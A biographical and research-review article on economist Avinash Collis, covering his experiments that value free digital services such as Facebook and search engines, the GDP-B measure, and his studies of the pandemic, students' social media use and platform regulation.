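# Avinash Collis: career and research on the value of digital goods and generative AI

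## Who Avinash Collis is and how he came to study technology

Avinash (Avi) Collis is an economist who measures what people gain from digital services that cost them little or nothing, such as search engines, online maps and social media. He is an associate professor at Carnegie Mellon University's Heinz College of Information Systems and Public Policy. He is best known for online experiments that offer people money to stop using a service for a while, and for GDP-B, a measure he and his co-authors devised to add the benefits of new and free goods to gross domestic product (GDP).

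Collis earned his doctorate at MIT's Sloan School of Management in 2020, then taught at the University of Texas at Austin before moving to Carnegie Mellon. He is also a fellow of the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab. His Stanford profile, *Avinash Collis*, lists him as a former member of the committee that advises the US government's statistical agencies, including the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which calculates GDP.

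### From Hyderabad to MIT

In an April 2022 podcast interview, McKinsey Global Institute's *Forward Thinking on measuring the value of the digital age*, Collis said he grew up in Hyderabad, in southern India. In the 1990s he watched information technology turn what he calls a "pretty average city" into one of the most important in the country, and that made him want to study computer science. He did not name his university, but his interviewer, Michael Chui, recalled it as the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Delhi. *Avinash Collis*, an entry in Coursalytics' directory of executive courses, also lists IIT Delhi, with the dates 2007 to 2011.

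Collis's path to economics began with a semester in France. He liked the country enough to return for a master's degree at a school in Paris that offered a double degree with a university in Mannheim, Germany. The university in Mannheim had a strong economics department, though Collis had little background in the subject.

He told Chui that an engineer puts all his energy into one part of a product, such as Amazon's "buy now" button. The button matters and takes a lot of engineering, but he had learned from internships that he cared more about the bigger picture. During the master's degree he also found out that business school professors do research as well as teach, and that some worked on questions he liked.

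Around the same time, he read *The Second Machine Age*, a book by the MIT researchers Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee about how digital technology affects work and prosperity. Collis credits it with inspiring him to study economics and apply it to technology. The book came out in 2014, three years after his first degree, so it probably influenced his choice of MIT more than his decision to leave engineering. He applied to MIT to work with Brynjolfsson, who became his doctoral adviser.

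Coursalytics lists him as a research assistant from 2015 to 2020 at the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, which Brynjolfsson directed. He was working on the topic of his doctorate almost from the start. In *New Measures of the U.S. Economy*, Aeppel (2017) described a 2016 project in which Brynjolfsson, Adam Saunders and "Avi Gannamaneni" were looking for a way to value free digital goods. According to an older profile by the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, the work won a best student paper award that year at the Workshop on Information Systems and Economics.

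Collis published as Avinash Gannamaneni up to 2018, so his early papers are found under that surname. *Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being* is the title of both his master's thesis (Gannamaneni, 2017) and a working paper (Brynjolfsson, Eggers and Gannamaneni, 2018). When a journal published the paper under the same title in March 2019, he used the name Collis and moved from third author to second (Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers, 2019).

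While still a student, he was one of the lead researchers of the MIT Measuring the Economy Project, according to *Avinash Collis*, his profile at Bruegel, a Brussels think tank where he spoke in December 2019. He finished his studies in June 2020 with the dissertation *How should we measure the digital economy?* (Collis, 2020), which brings together the experiments on free services, GDP-B, a model of online platforms and a trial of social media's effects on university students.

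A few co-authors recur in this work. Brynjolfsson, who later left MIT for Stanford, is the senior figure in the research on free goods. Felix Eggers, then at the University of Groningen in the Netherlands and later at Copenhagen Business School, designed and ran the choice experiments with Brynjolfsson and Collis. The economists Erwin Diewert, who is Canadian, and Kevin Fox joined the three on *GDP-B* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2019), which incorporates the experimental results into national accounting. Seth Benzell, an economist at Chapman University, worked with Collis on research about the COVID-19 pandemic.

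### What GDP counts

GDP is the market value of all final goods and services produced in an economy in a period. "Final" means that a loaf of bread counts but the flour the baker bought does not, since the price of the loaf already covers the flour. The economist Simon Kuznets developed the measure in the 1930s and warned in 1934 that a nation's welfare "can scarcely be inferred" from it. Collis accepts GDP as a measure of production, and told Chui that he is a big fan of it, but he objects to treating it as a measure of how well people live.

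For most of the twentieth century the habit did limited harm. If a country buys twice as many cars at the same price, spending on cars doubles, and the benefit to drivers roughly doubles too. Digital goods break the link between spending and benefit. Making one more copy of a music file or a web page costs almost nothing, and competition pushes prices down towards the cost of that extra copy, so many of these goods end up free. GDP weights each good by its price, so a good with a price of zero has a weight of zero, as Brynjolfsson and Collis explain in *How should we measure the digital economy*. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point to the odd result that the information sector made up about 4 to 5 percent of US GDP in 2016, the same share as 35 years earlier.

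Collis's favourite illustration is the encyclopedia. A set of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* used to cost several thousand dollars, and every sale counted towards GDP. Readers then moved to Wikipedia, which is free and written by volunteers. *Britannica* stopped printing in 2012, after 244 years. Brynjolfsson and colleagues wrote in their 2018 working paper that Wikipedia had more than 60 times as many articles, and cited a 2005 comparison by Giles in which the two were about equally accurate. Wikipedia's only contribution to GDP is the small cost of running its servers and the donations that cover it. GDP therefore falls even though more people use an encyclopedia and have more articles to read.

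Music followed the same pattern. According to the working paper, the number of units of music people bought rose from under 1 billion to over 1.5 billion between 2004 and 2008, while the recording industry's revenue fell by 40 percent. In his Bruegel talk, *How should we measure the digital economy?*, Collis (2019) classed such cases as "transition goods", where GDP and the benefit to consumers move in opposite directions. He distinguished them from purely digital goods, such as free phone maps, which benefit people without changing GDP.

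Statisticians could in principle add free services to GDP, because they already count some things that nobody buys. Aeppel describes two hurdles. The first is the "production boundary", which separates economic output from ordinary life. A coffee that a barista sells at work counts as output, but one the barista makes at home doesn't. The second hurdle is finding a believable value. For owner-occupied houses, statisticians use the rent on similar homes, and estimates of this kind made up almost one dollar in six of US GDP in 2014. But many digital goods have no close equivalent with a price. Aeppel gives the example of Google search, which had no similar paid rival at the time.

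Advertising revenue, an obvious substitute that Chui raised with Collis, doesn't work for services such as Wikipedia, which carry no ads. Where there are ads, advertisers pay for views regardless of how interested the viewer is. The 2018 paper compares Google's 2011 advertising revenue of about $36 billion with an estimate by Hal Varian, an economist at Google, that its users gained between $65 billion and $150 billion. The size of the estimate deserves some caution because it comes from inside the company, but the argument does not depend on it.

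Other economists had inferred value from the time people spend online. Collis objects that a bad search engine takes more of a user's time than a good one.

The subject drew attention partly because official productivity growth had slowed. US output per hour of work grew by 2.8 percent a year from 1995 to 2004 but by only 1.3 percent a year from 2005 to 2015, and some economists suspected that unmeasured digital benefits explained the gap. Brynjolfsson and Collis do not draw that conclusion. Unmeasured benefits could explain the slowdown only if they had grown, and GDP also missed a great deal in earlier decades, because antibiotics, radio and television were worth far more to people than they paid for them.

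### Consumer surplus, and two ways to ask about it

GDP leaves out what economists call consumer surplus, the value a user gets from a good beyond what he or she pays for it. In the 2019 article's example, someone who would have paid up to $100 for a pair of shoes but pays $70 gains $30 of surplus, while GDP records the $70.

The same arithmetic works for the encyclopedia. In an invented example, one family values an encyclopedia at $2,000, another values it at $400, and a printed set costs $1,500. Only the first family buys it, which adds $1,500 to GDP and leaves a consumer surplus of $500. If an equally good encyclopedia then appears online for free, spending falls to zero and consumer surplus rises to $2,400, because both families use it and neither pays.

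Of that $1,900 gain, $1,500 is money that used to go to the publisher. Only the other $400, from the family that could not justify the price before, has no matching loss of revenue. Collis's own diagram at Bruegel shows this split, with the producer's loss marked as part of the consumer's gain. In the McKinsey interview he was looser and called the surplus from Wikipedia "pure welfare" on top of GDP. The diagram is the better guide. (The publisher also saves the cost of paper, printing and sales staff, which the simple version leaves out.)

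In *Harvard Business Review* in 2019, Brynjolfsson and Collis put Wikipedia's median value to US consumers at about $150 a year and its total surplus at roughly $42 billion. Dividing the total by the median gives 280 million people, close to the number of people online in the country at the time. That makes the total rough, since a sum over the whole population requires the average rather than the median.

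The 2018 paper cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that companies kept only 3.7 percent of the social gains from their technological advances between 1948 and 2001, while consumers got the rest. This is a good reason to focus on consumers rather than producers.

Statistical agencies have nonetheless made little use of consumer surplus, because nobody can observe it directly in a sale. Economists usually look at how purchases change as prices change, and from this estimate how much buyers would have paid. This doesn't work for a good that has always been free, because its price has never changed. The remaining option is to ask people, and there are two ways to do it.

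Willingness to pay (WTP) is the most a person would pay to get a good. Willingness to accept (WTA) is the smallest payment for which a person would give up a good he or she already has. The 2018 paper defines both by the point at which a person is indifferent. In slightly simplified notation, with *U* for how well off the person is and *y* for income:

*U*(with the service, *y* − WTP) = *U*(without the service, *y*)

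*U*(with the service, *y*) = *U*(without the service, *y* + WTA)

In the first line, the person starts without the service, and WTP is the price that would exactly cancel out the benefit of getting it. In the second, the person starts with the service, and WTA is the payment that exactly makes up for losing it.

According to the paper, the two sums should in theory be equal. In experiments, WTA is usually higher. One explanation is the endowment effect, people's tendency to value a thing more once they have it. Another is that people can't pay more than they can afford, but they can demand any amount as compensation. A commuter might refuse to pay more than $5 a month for a maps app but want $40 to go without it.

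Collis and his co-authors asked people how much money they would accept to give up a service (WTA), rather than how much they would pay for it (WTP). Users of Facebook or Google already have the service and paid nothing to get it, so giving it up is the realistic change to ask about. WTP also works badly for things that people expect to be free, because some respondents name a very low price in protest. Collis told Chui that the median person says zero when asked what they would pay for Facebook, and he attributed this to the many substitutes. Substitutes cannot be the whole explanation, since a person who gives up Facebook for money has the same ones available.

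The 2019 article defines consumer surplus through willingness to pay (WTP) but measures willingness to accept (WTA), so its dollar figures may be well above what the definition calls for. Collis accepts that the two measures are not comparable, so he focuses on how WTA changes from year to year and puts less weight on its level. This works as long as the gap between WTA and WTP stays about the same over time, which WTA figures alone cannot show. It also helps GDP-B less than it helps the surveys, because adding the value of Facebook to GDP requires a dollar amount.

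## Research at MIT on the value of free digital services

Collis, Brynjolfsson and Eggers named a price for Facebook and asked people to answer yes or no. They didn't ask people to name their own price because few have ever thought about what Facebook is worth to them, so they answer that question poorly.

### How the choice experiment works

Each person gets one offer of money to give up Facebook for a month, which they can accept or decline. The amount varies randomly from person to person. In the main Facebook experiment, it was $1, $1,000 or a multiple of $10 from $10 to $100.

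One person's answer provides little information, since someone who turns down $40 might have taken $41 or held out for $4,000. But when 200 or more people are offered each sum, the share who turn it down shows how many users value a month of Facebook above that amount. Plotting these shares against the sums gives a demand curve.

The researchers then fit a smooth line through the points with a logit model, a standard way of relating a yes-or-no choice to a number. With *E* for the offer in dollars, the 2016 estimates in the working paper by Brynjolfsson and colleagues give:

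share who keep Facebook = 1 / (1 + exp(0.309 ln *E* − 1.200))

The median valuation is between $48 and $49. At that offer, *E*, users split evenly, because 0.309 ln *E* equals 1.200.

The line is very flat. By the same formula, 62 percent of users would keep Facebook if offered $10 to give it up, and 44 percent would keep it if offered $100. Because raising the offer tenfold persuades fewer than one in five users to leave, a small error in the shares changes the median a lot.

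The researchers told participants that they would pick one in every 200 and carry out that person's choice. This made the experiment incentive-compatible, meaning that participants could not get a better offer by misstating their preferences. Those picked who had chosen the money had to stay off Facebook for a month to receive it. The researchers checked for logins remotely, since Facebook let people see when a friend was last online. A person could evade this check by opening a second account, which the researchers later gave as a reason for not attempting a year-long experiment with real money.

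### What people wanted for giving up each service

The Facebook experiment covered 2,885 American users from a commercial survey panel, 1,497 of them in summer 2016 and 1,388 a year later. Quotas for age, gender and region matched the sample to the census. The researchers also listed a made-up online service and dropped anyone who claimed to use it.

In the 2019 article, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that the median user would need $48.49 to give up Facebook for a month in 2016 and $37.76 in 2017. The 95 percent confidence intervals, $32 to $72 and $27 to $52, overlap, so the drop may be due to chance. People who spent more time on Facebook or had more friends there wanted more money to leave. Users of Instagram or YouTube wanted less, as one would expect if those services are partial substitutes for Facebook.

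The team also made real offers to students in a Dutch laboratory. The median student wanted €536 to go without WhatsApp for a month, compared with €97 for Facebook and €59 for phone maps. The median was €6.79 for Instagram, €2.17 for Snapchat, €1.52 for LinkedIn and zero for Twitter. The students explained that they used WhatsApp to organise their lives with family, friends and classmates. Americans in another of the team's surveys ranked WhatsApp last among 25 goods and services. The difference reflects a network effect, in which a service's value to one user depends on who else uses it. Each student was also pricing the loss of WhatsApp while everyone else kept using it.

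To value whole categories of services, the researchers used Google's survey tool, which shows readers a question before giving them access to paid content. They asked how much money people would accept to lose every service in a category for a year. They collected 64,940 answers, which cost as little as 10 cents each. No one actually lost a service or received the money, so all the figures below are hypothetical.

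| Category | Median, 2016 | Median, 2017 | 95% interval, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search engines | $14,760 | $17,530 | $13,947–$22,080 |
| Email | $6,139 | $8,414 | $6,886–$10,218 |
| Maps | $2,693 | $3,648 | $2,687–$5,051 |
| Video | $991 | $1,173 | $940–$1,490 |
| E-commerce | $634 | $842 | $700–$1,020 |
| Social media | $205 | $322 | $240–$432 |
| Music | $140 | $168 | $129–$217 |
| Messaging | $135 | $155 | $114–$210 |

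### How far to trust the numbers

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University who co-writes the blog *Marginal Revolution*, did not believe the search figure. His doubt is understandable. Although medians cannot strictly be added, the eight for 2017 total about $32,000, more than half of US GDP per person that year.

Collis and his coauthors explain the high values by noting that many people need search and email for their jobs, and that people who lose an entire category have nothing to switch to. Both points are fair, but GDP already includes what people produce at work with the help of a search engine, so adding the full $17,530 to it would count some of that twice. They also note that their total is close to an estimate based on device prices and data use.

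The team's own cross-check produced lower dollar values. It used best-worst scaling, which ranks goods by asking people to pick the best and worst options from short lists. The team showed 503 Americans three losses at a time, some of them pay cuts, such as "earning $500 less for 1 year". By this measure, losing all search engines was as bad as a pay cut of $564. Losing the entire internet, including search, was as bad as a pay cut of $9,694, a little over half the value the Google survey gives for search alone.

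Brynjolfsson and colleagues emphasise that the two methods rank the services in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.911 between the valuations. They attribute the lower pay-cut figures to the form of the question, since accepting a pay cut is closer to willingness to pay (WTP) than to willingness to accept (WTA). But the WTA figure is about 31 times the pay-cut figure for search and about 157 times for maps, so no single correction would convert one set of figures into the other.

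A later survey also points to a smaller total. In slides from May 2025, Brynjolfsson and colleagues give a preliminary surplus of $900 a month for 24 digital categories, including the one that covers ChatGPT. That is $10,800 a year, a third of the 2017 total for eight categories.

The team also tested for hypothetical bias, the gap between what people say they would do and what they do when the choice is real. They put the Facebook question to another 2,878 people without any real consequences. These people asked for much less than those whose choices were real, whereas the usual worry is that people exaggerate when nothing is at stake. Their median was $13.80 in 2016, compared with $48.49 with real money, and $9.18 in 2017, compared with $37.76.

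Collis and his coauthors infer that the hypothetical category figures may be too low. That would make search worth even more than $17,530, which is hard to believe. The test covered only Facebook, and the real offer required participants to provide an email address and let strangers monitor them. Some may have turned the money down for that reason. If so, part of the $48 is compensation for those conditions.

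Collis replies, as he does about the gap between willingness to accept and willingness to pay, that changes over time matter more than levels. Policymakers, for example, care more about GDP growth than about its level. The Facebook data offer some support, since the median valuation fell in both cases, by about a fifth with real money at stake and by about a third without it.

The changes are very noisy. Over the same year, the hypothetical median for all social media rose by 57 percent while Facebook's fell, and in both cases the intervals overlap. The team calculated that estimating Facebook's median to within $10 either way would require about 6,000 people. It has repeated the survey with real offers, reaching eight waves by 2024, but each wave had only about 1,500 people.

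Research by others supports the rough size of Collis's Facebook estimate. In a 2018 article in *PLOS ONE*, Jay Corrigan and colleagues ran three auctions in which people bid for payments to deactivate their accounts for up to a year, and the winners had to follow through. On average, users wanted more than $1,000 to deactivate for a year. Collis's monthly medians, multiplied by twelve, come to between $450 and $580. The results are fairly consistent, because a minority who demand very large sums raise the average but have little effect on the median.

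Diane Coyle and David Nguyen asked people in Britain hypothetical questions about free and paid services shortly before the pandemic and again during the 2020 lockdown. The valuations changed broadly as one would expect with people stuck at home, which suggests the method can detect the effect of a large shock. The result is weaker evidence that it can detect ordinary changes from one year to the next. Both researchers later joined the GDP-B project, Nguyen on the research team and Coyle on its advisory committee.

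### GDP-B: adding free goods to GDP

Collis, Brynjolfsson and Eggers had estimated Facebook's value, but there was no agreed way to include it in national accounts. With Diewert and Fox, they developed a method called GDP-B. They released it in a working paper in March 2019, and the *American Economic Journal: Macroeconomics* published the final article in 2025.

The simpler of their two methods uses WTA directly. In a 2023 manuscript, Brynjolfsson and colleagues take *m*, the total that users would accept to give up the free good, and add it to ordinary GDP to get "total income", *T*:

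*T* = GDP + *m*

GDP-B growth = (*T*₁ / *T*₀) / *P*

Here 0 and 1 mark the earlier and later year, and *P* is the rise in prices between them. For Facebook, the years are 2003, just before its launch, and 2017. The median for 2016 and 2017 combined was $42.17 a month, or $506 a year. The annual figure is twelve times the monthly one, although the paper's hypothetical surveys suggested that people want only about ten times as much for a year as for a month. With 202 million American users, *m* is $102 billion.

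US GDP rose from $11.51 trillion in 2003 to $19.39 trillion in 2017, while GDP-B rose from the same starting figure to $19.49 trillion. Prices rose by about 31 percent over the period. After inflation, GDP grew by 28.82 percent and GDP-B by 29.50 percent. The difference of 0.68 percentage points, spread over fourteen years, is the reported 0.05 points a year.

The other method gives 0.11 points. It needs a reservation price, the price at which nobody would want the good at all. The idea is that in 2003 Facebook was in effect so expensive that no one used it, and that its price then fell. Slightly rearranged, the formula is:

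added growth = (*γw*₀ − *w*₁) × users / (GDP₂₀₀₃ × (*γ* + *P*))

The reservation price in 2003 dollars is *w*₀, the $506 is *w*₁, and *γ* converts 2003 dollars into 2017 dollars. The result depends almost entirely on *w*₀, which nobody can observe. The researchers estimate it at $2,152 a year by dropping the answers to the $1 and $1,000 offers and extending their demand curve to the point where no users are left. With those answers included, the estimate would have been $8,126. A rule of thumb from earlier work on breakfast cereal, which sets the reservation price at twice the median, gives $780.

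With these prices, the formula gives estimates from 0.02 points a year under the cereal rule to 0.48 with the full data. *The Digital Economy, GDP and Consumer Welfare*, a November 2018 draft of the same research, also put Facebook's contribution at nearly 0.5 points. Leaving out the extreme offers is reasonable because a few careless answers there can change the result a lot, but this choice about two data points cut the headline number by more than three quarters. The 0.05 from the total income method is safer because it doesn't need a reservation price.

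Paul Schreyer, a statistician at the OECD, reworked the problem in *A Note on the Value of Free Services* (2019) and got a different range. He estimated that counting Facebook would change annual growth by between −0.04 and about +0.2 percentage points, depending on the size of network effects. He nevertheless called GDP-B "inspiring" and later joined Coyle on the project's advisory committee.

Schreyer also helped explain who produces the extra value of Facebook, a question that arises because national accounts match everything people consume with something that someone produces. In his view, users produce it by combining the free service with their own time and devices to make leisure for themselves, much as a home cook makes dinner.

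A more familiar objection is that Facebook isn't free, because users give up their data and attention. Collis and his coauthors reply that the experiment already accounts for this. A person who resents the ads or the tracking will accept less money to leave, so the answers measure the benefit after subtracting those drawbacks.

### Smartphone cameras

GDP-B also covers paid goods whose prices don't fully reflect how much they have improved. The authors give the example of the smartphone camera, which reduced sales of separate cameras much as Wikipedia reduced sales of encyclopedias.

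The researchers ran a lottery with 213 Dutch students to estimate the value of smartphone cameras. Each student named the smallest payment they would accept to lose their phone's cameras for a month, and the researchers then drew a price at random. If the price was higher than the student's figure, the student would receive that price and give up the cameras. The researchers carried this out for one in fifty participants, covering the lenses with signed tape that broke if peeled off. The median was about €68 a month, with a wide confidence interval of €34 to €137. That is more than €800 a year for a part that costs roughly $20 to $35 to make.

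The 2023 manuscript gives three figures for how much the value of smartphone cameras adds to growth: 0.63 percentage points a year in the abstract, 0.62 in the conclusion and 0.21 in the section with the calculation. That section compares the cameras' value to about 12 million Dutch smartphone users in one quarter with Dutch GDP in that quarter. But the authors calculate the quarterly value by multiplying the monthly value by four instead of three. Correcting this lowers 0.21 to about 0.16.

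The 0.63 is three times 0.21. The method would produce the larger number if a whole year of camera use were set against a single quarter of GDP, but this is only a guess, because the authors do not explain it. Either way, the 0.63 figure is unreliable. Marginal Revolution's *A new measurement for the value of free goods* (2025) quoted it from the abstract of the forthcoming article, but the published abstract has no percentages.

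### A dashboard instead of one number

Collis argues for a dashboard of measures that policymakers would read side by side, rather than for replacing GDP with GDP-B. The May 2025 slides outline how GDP-B could expand in stages to cover market goods, digital goods, goods that nobody sells, the use of time, and finally things like health and social connections. Statistical agencies could publish the results in separate tables without changing official GDP.

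A choice experiment measures only what a service is worth to the person answering, which is one reason to use several measures. It misses harm to others, such as the spread of false news, and it counts a habit that someone would like to break as a benefit. The slides cite research by Hunter Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song, who attribute 31 percent of social media use to a lack of self-control. Collis studied the effect on users in another part of his thesis, the trial with university students.

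Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, asked in an October 2019 speech whether official statistics were missing the value of fast internet connections and smartphones. In a footnote to the speech, *Data-Dependent Monetary Policy in an Evolving Economy* (Powell, 2019), he cited the Facebook experiment, published months earlier, and its figure of $48 a month.

The growth estimate in Powell's speech came from other researchers, David Byrne and Carol Corrado, who value digital services by the volume of data that flows to people's devices. Their method would add about half a percentage point a year to GDP growth since 2007. It would also add about a quarter of a point a year to growth in the previous couple of decades, so Powell concluded that such mismeasurement probably explained only part of the productivity slowdown.

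## Work at the University of Texas at Austin on the pandemic and social media

Collis listed the University of Texas at Austin as an affiliation by June 2020, the month he finished his doctorate. The university's *Red McCombs School of Business Faculty* (2022) lists him as an assistant professor in the Department of Information, Risk, and Operations Management. According to his biography from that time, which Coursalytics reproduces, he taught technology strategy and already held his MIT and Stanford fellowships. By September 2023 he had moved to Carnegie Mellon.

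### Two pandemic studies

When governments closed public places in spring 2020, they had to weigh the risk of infection in each type of place against how much people would miss it. In *Rationing social contact during the COVID-19 pandemic*, Benzell, Collis and Nicolaides (2020) used smartphone location data, consumer surveys and economic statistics to compare 26 categories of American shops, entertainment venues and services on 13 dimensions of risk and importance. Cafes, gyms and museums were among the places with low importance relative to their risk, according to a University of Washington summary.

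Collis told Chui that officials did not seem to have used data to decide what to close. But Benzell and colleagues found that between February and March 2020, visits fell more at the places that should have closed first according to their ranking, so officials and the public together got the order roughly right.

The other project was a global experiment on vaccination. Moehring, Collis and colleagues (2023), in *Providing normative information increases intentions to accept a COVID-19 vaccine*, found that people became more willing to accept a vaccine after learning how many others would. One likely reason is that people underestimate how many others get vaccinated, according to *Collis, Avinash*, a page on Texas McCombs' news site. The result concerns intentions, which are easier to change than behavior.

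### Limiting students' social media

Choice experiments measure the monetary value people place on social media, but not whether it makes them happier. In *Effects of restricting social media usage on wellbeing and performance*, Collis and Eggers (2022) tested this with students at a large European university during the 2018–19 academic year.

The students installed RescueTime, a program that logs time spent on each app and website. During the first of three academic quarters, the researchers only observed them. In the second, they asked a randomly chosen half to spend no more than 10 minutes a day on Facebook, Instagram and Snapchat. The program blocked the services after 10 minutes, although students could switch the block off. Those who stayed under the limit all quarter had a chance to win prize money. The researchers used the third quarter to see whether any effects lasted. Of the 191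 students who started, 122 supplied enough data for the main analysis, 60 with the limit and 62 without.

Among Android users, whose phones the program could track, students with the limit averaged 8.1 minutes a day on the three services, compared with 24.2 minutes for the others. The students with the limit did not spend less time on their devices overall. Their use of instant messaging, nearly all of it WhatsApp, rose from 25.1 to 28.8 minutes a day, while the control group's fell from 21.8 to 15.2. The authors conclude that students replaced social media with messaging, but almost two-thirds of the estimated effect on messaging comes from the drop in the control group.

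Life satisfaction fell by an estimated 0.25 points under the limit, on a scale from 5 to 35 where the average student scored 25, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. Mental well-being and grades did not change significantly either. Students with the limit attempted about three more course credits than the control group but did not pass more courses.

Collis and Eggers's conclusion that social media use "does not cause lower well-being or poor academic performance" is too strong. They calculated that the trial could reliably detect only a change of at least 2.5 points in life satisfaction, or half a standard deviation, which would be a remarkably large effect from cutting app use by a quarter of an hour a day.

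Hunter Allcott and colleagues tested a stronger treatment in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), in which users deactivated Facebook for a month. Four of the study's 11 measures of well-being improved. Collis and Eggers describe the effects in this and similar trials as small, and a small effect could easily go undetected among 122 students.

The authors also discuss competition policy, arguing that Facebook and WhatsApp compete if students turn to WhatsApp when they lose Facebook. Facebook had told the European Commission that the two did not compete before the Commission approved its purchase of WhatsApp in 2014.

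### Simulating a tax on Facebook, or a breakup

Benzell and Collis developed the platform model in Collis's dissertation into *Regulating Digital Platform Monopolies* (2022), which simulates what happens to users when a government taxes or breaks up a service with network effects.

The researchers surveyed more than 57,000 American internet users through the same Google tool that Collis had used at MIT. They divided people into 12 groups by age and gender. They asked how much money people would accept to give up Facebook, and how much to give up only some of their connections there. They used the answers to estimate how much each group values the presence of every other group.

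In the model, people use Facebook if the value of their connections, minus the annoyance of ads, is greater than the value of what they could do instead. When some people leave, Facebook becomes less useful to their friends, some of whom leave too.

Facebook decides how many ads to show. Benzell and Collis calculate that if it cared only about current revenue, it would show so many that usage would fall by 49 percent. Since it shows fewer, they infer that it also values having a large number of users. In simplified form, Facebook picks the level of advertising, *a*, that maximises:

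(1 − *t*) × *R*(*a*) + *s* × *N*(*a*)

Here *R* is advertising revenue, *t* is the tax rate on it, *N* is the number of users, and *s* is the value Facebook places on a user beyond the revenue that user brings in now. If *s* were zero, the tax would not change how many ads Facebook shows, because the number of ads that maximises revenue also maximises 97 percent of revenue. If *s* is above zero, the tax makes ads less attractive relative to users, so Facebook shows fewer ads. A tax on each user has the opposite effect because it reduces *s*.

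Benzell and Collis simulated six policies:

| Policy | Change in welfare |
|---|---|
| 3% tax on advertising revenue | +1.1% |
| Tax per user that raises the same amount | −0.1% (users' surplus only) |
| Paying all current advertising revenue to users | +30.3% |
| Perfect competition between services whose users can reach each other | +4.8% |
| Split into two monopolies, each with half the population | −84.7% |
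| Breakup that lowers quality and puts 5% of people off Facebook | −10.1% |

The gain from paying users is large, but the researchers acknowledge that people would create fake accounts to collect the money. The 84.7 percent loss is a worst case, in which the two halves neither compete nor let their users contact each other. The results for the two taxes depend on *s*, which nobody can observe, so the researchers set it at the value that makes Facebook's current level of advertising its best choice.

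The average user values Facebook at about $79 a month, compared with advertising revenue of $11.67 per user, according to a policy brief on the model from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI. In *Evaluating Antitrust Remedies for Platform Monopolies*, Benzell and Chang (2023) later proposed that courts and regulators use the model.

### How much of the value comes from friends

Collis returned to network effects with Benzell, Nicolaides and Sinan Aral of MIT. *Measuring Social Media Network Effects* (Aral, Benzell and colleagues, 2025) estimated how much of a platform's value comes from the particular people a user is connected to. The researchers surveyed 19,923 American users of Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn and X in two waves between 2021 and 2023. In the first wave, each person named eight connections, including their four closest, and ranked them by value. In the second, people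 chose between keeping a platform and each of a series of payments for leaving it for a month. The researchers followed up on the choices of one in every hundred people.

In the June 2026 revision, the average user values Facebook at $101 a month, Instagram at $91, LinkedIn at $87 and X at $78. Direct connections account for 23.7 percent of that value on Facebook and 8.1 percent on X. The rest comes from other parts of each platform, which would include strangers' posts.

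The dollar figures are averages, so they are not comparable with the medians Collis found for Facebook while at MIT. The authors advise some caution about their totals, which reach $215 billion a year for Facebook in the United States.

The shares are also uncertain because the researchers compared people who already had many connections with people who had few, rather than adding or removing connections at random. Someone with 800 Facebook friends may value the site more for reasons unrelated to how many friends they have.

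Aral and colleagues also found that people value a connection more if they are linked to the same person on another platform. They infer that platforms complement each other, whereas Collis and Eggers concluded that messaging and social media are substitutes. The two studies cover different services, so both could be right. But people probably connect on several platforms with the people they care about most, which would produce the same pattern even if the platforms were substitutes. Aral and colleagues adjust for how often people see each other, but they accept that only an experiment could settle the question.

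### Ten services in 13 countries

In his April 2022 interview with the McKinsey Global Institute, Collis said he suspected that free digital services reduce inequality in welfare, because a WhatsApp user in India gets the same app as one in the United States. He had not yet tested this hypothesis.

A survey that could test this ran from 25 March to 7 April that year. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues conducted it with Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, and reported the results in *The Digital Welfare of Nations* (2023). Meta showed invitations at the top of users' Facebook feeds in 13 countries, including the United States, Germany, Japan, Mexico and Romania, and 39,717 people took part.

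The team repeated the Facebook experiment from MIT with offers of $5 to $100, and each answer had a 2 percent chance of being carried out. Of the participants, 81 percent turned down $5 and 24 percent turned down $100. The median valuation was $31 a month overall and ranged from $11 in Romania to $57 in Norway.

Meta could check who had left Facebook, but the team had no way to check this for the other services it wanted to value. For those it used best-worst scaling, in which participants picked the best and worst of three options, such as losing YouTube for a month, not meeting friends in person for a month, or a sum of money. The team used their answers to score each loss. Participants minded losing Google Search most, even more than not seeing their friends in person.

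The researchers then used the real Facebook offers to convert these scores into dollars. For example, if Facebook is worth $30 a month in some country and losing Google Search there counts as twice as bad as losing Facebook, Search is worth $60 a month. They did this for all nine other services in each country, then multiplied by the number of Facebook users and by 12 to get a yearly total.

The ten services came to $2.52 trillion a year, or 5.95 percent of the 13 countries' combined GDP. Facebook accounted for $246 billion of this. The total is roughly $3,800 per user, far less than the total of about $32,000 for the eight categories in the 2017 survey, though that survey covered only Americans and asked about losing whole categories.

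Every other value is a multiple of Facebook's, so a 10 percent error in the Facebook figure would change the total by about $250 billion. The multiples are also a weak point, because this kind of model estimates how far apart two scores are but has no natural zero. Calling something "twice as bad" therefore requires a further assumption. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe the conversion in words but give no formula.

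The team selected 381 participants to deactivate their Facebook accounts, but only 113 did so and qualified for payment. The process took at least eight clicks, and some people may have missed the email. Others may have decided they would rather keep Facebook, in which case the true median is higher than $31.

### Do poorer people gain more?

Within countries, the value of Facebook was about the same in poor and wealthy areas. The same dollar amount is a larger share of a smaller income, so the authors conclude that poorer people gain more relative to their income. They did not know anyone's income, so they used the wealth of the area where Facebook estimated the person lived. They acknowledge that errors in these data could hide a real difference between rich and poor.

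The comparison between countries is less convincing because the result depends on including Mexico. Where GDP per person was 10 percent higher, people valued the ten services about 6.8 percent more, which would make the services worth more relative to income in poorer countries. Without Mexico, the increase is 9 percent, which is close to proportional.

The paper's p-values test only whether value rises with income, but the claim about inequality requires value to rise *more slowly* than income. The p-value for the estimate without Mexico implies that the estimate is only about half a standard error below a proportional rise, so the data from the other 12 countries are consistent with no reduction in inequality.

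### Meta's role

Four of the eight authors, Asad Liaqat, Daley Kutzman, Haritz Garro and Daniel Deisenroth, were Meta employees with a financial interest in the company. A fifth, Nils Wernerfelt, worked there during the research. Brynjolfsson and Collis disclose that Meta had given them unrestricted gifts. In his work with Benzell on the Facebook model, Collis also discloses that he received Meta funding for other research after that work was largely complete.

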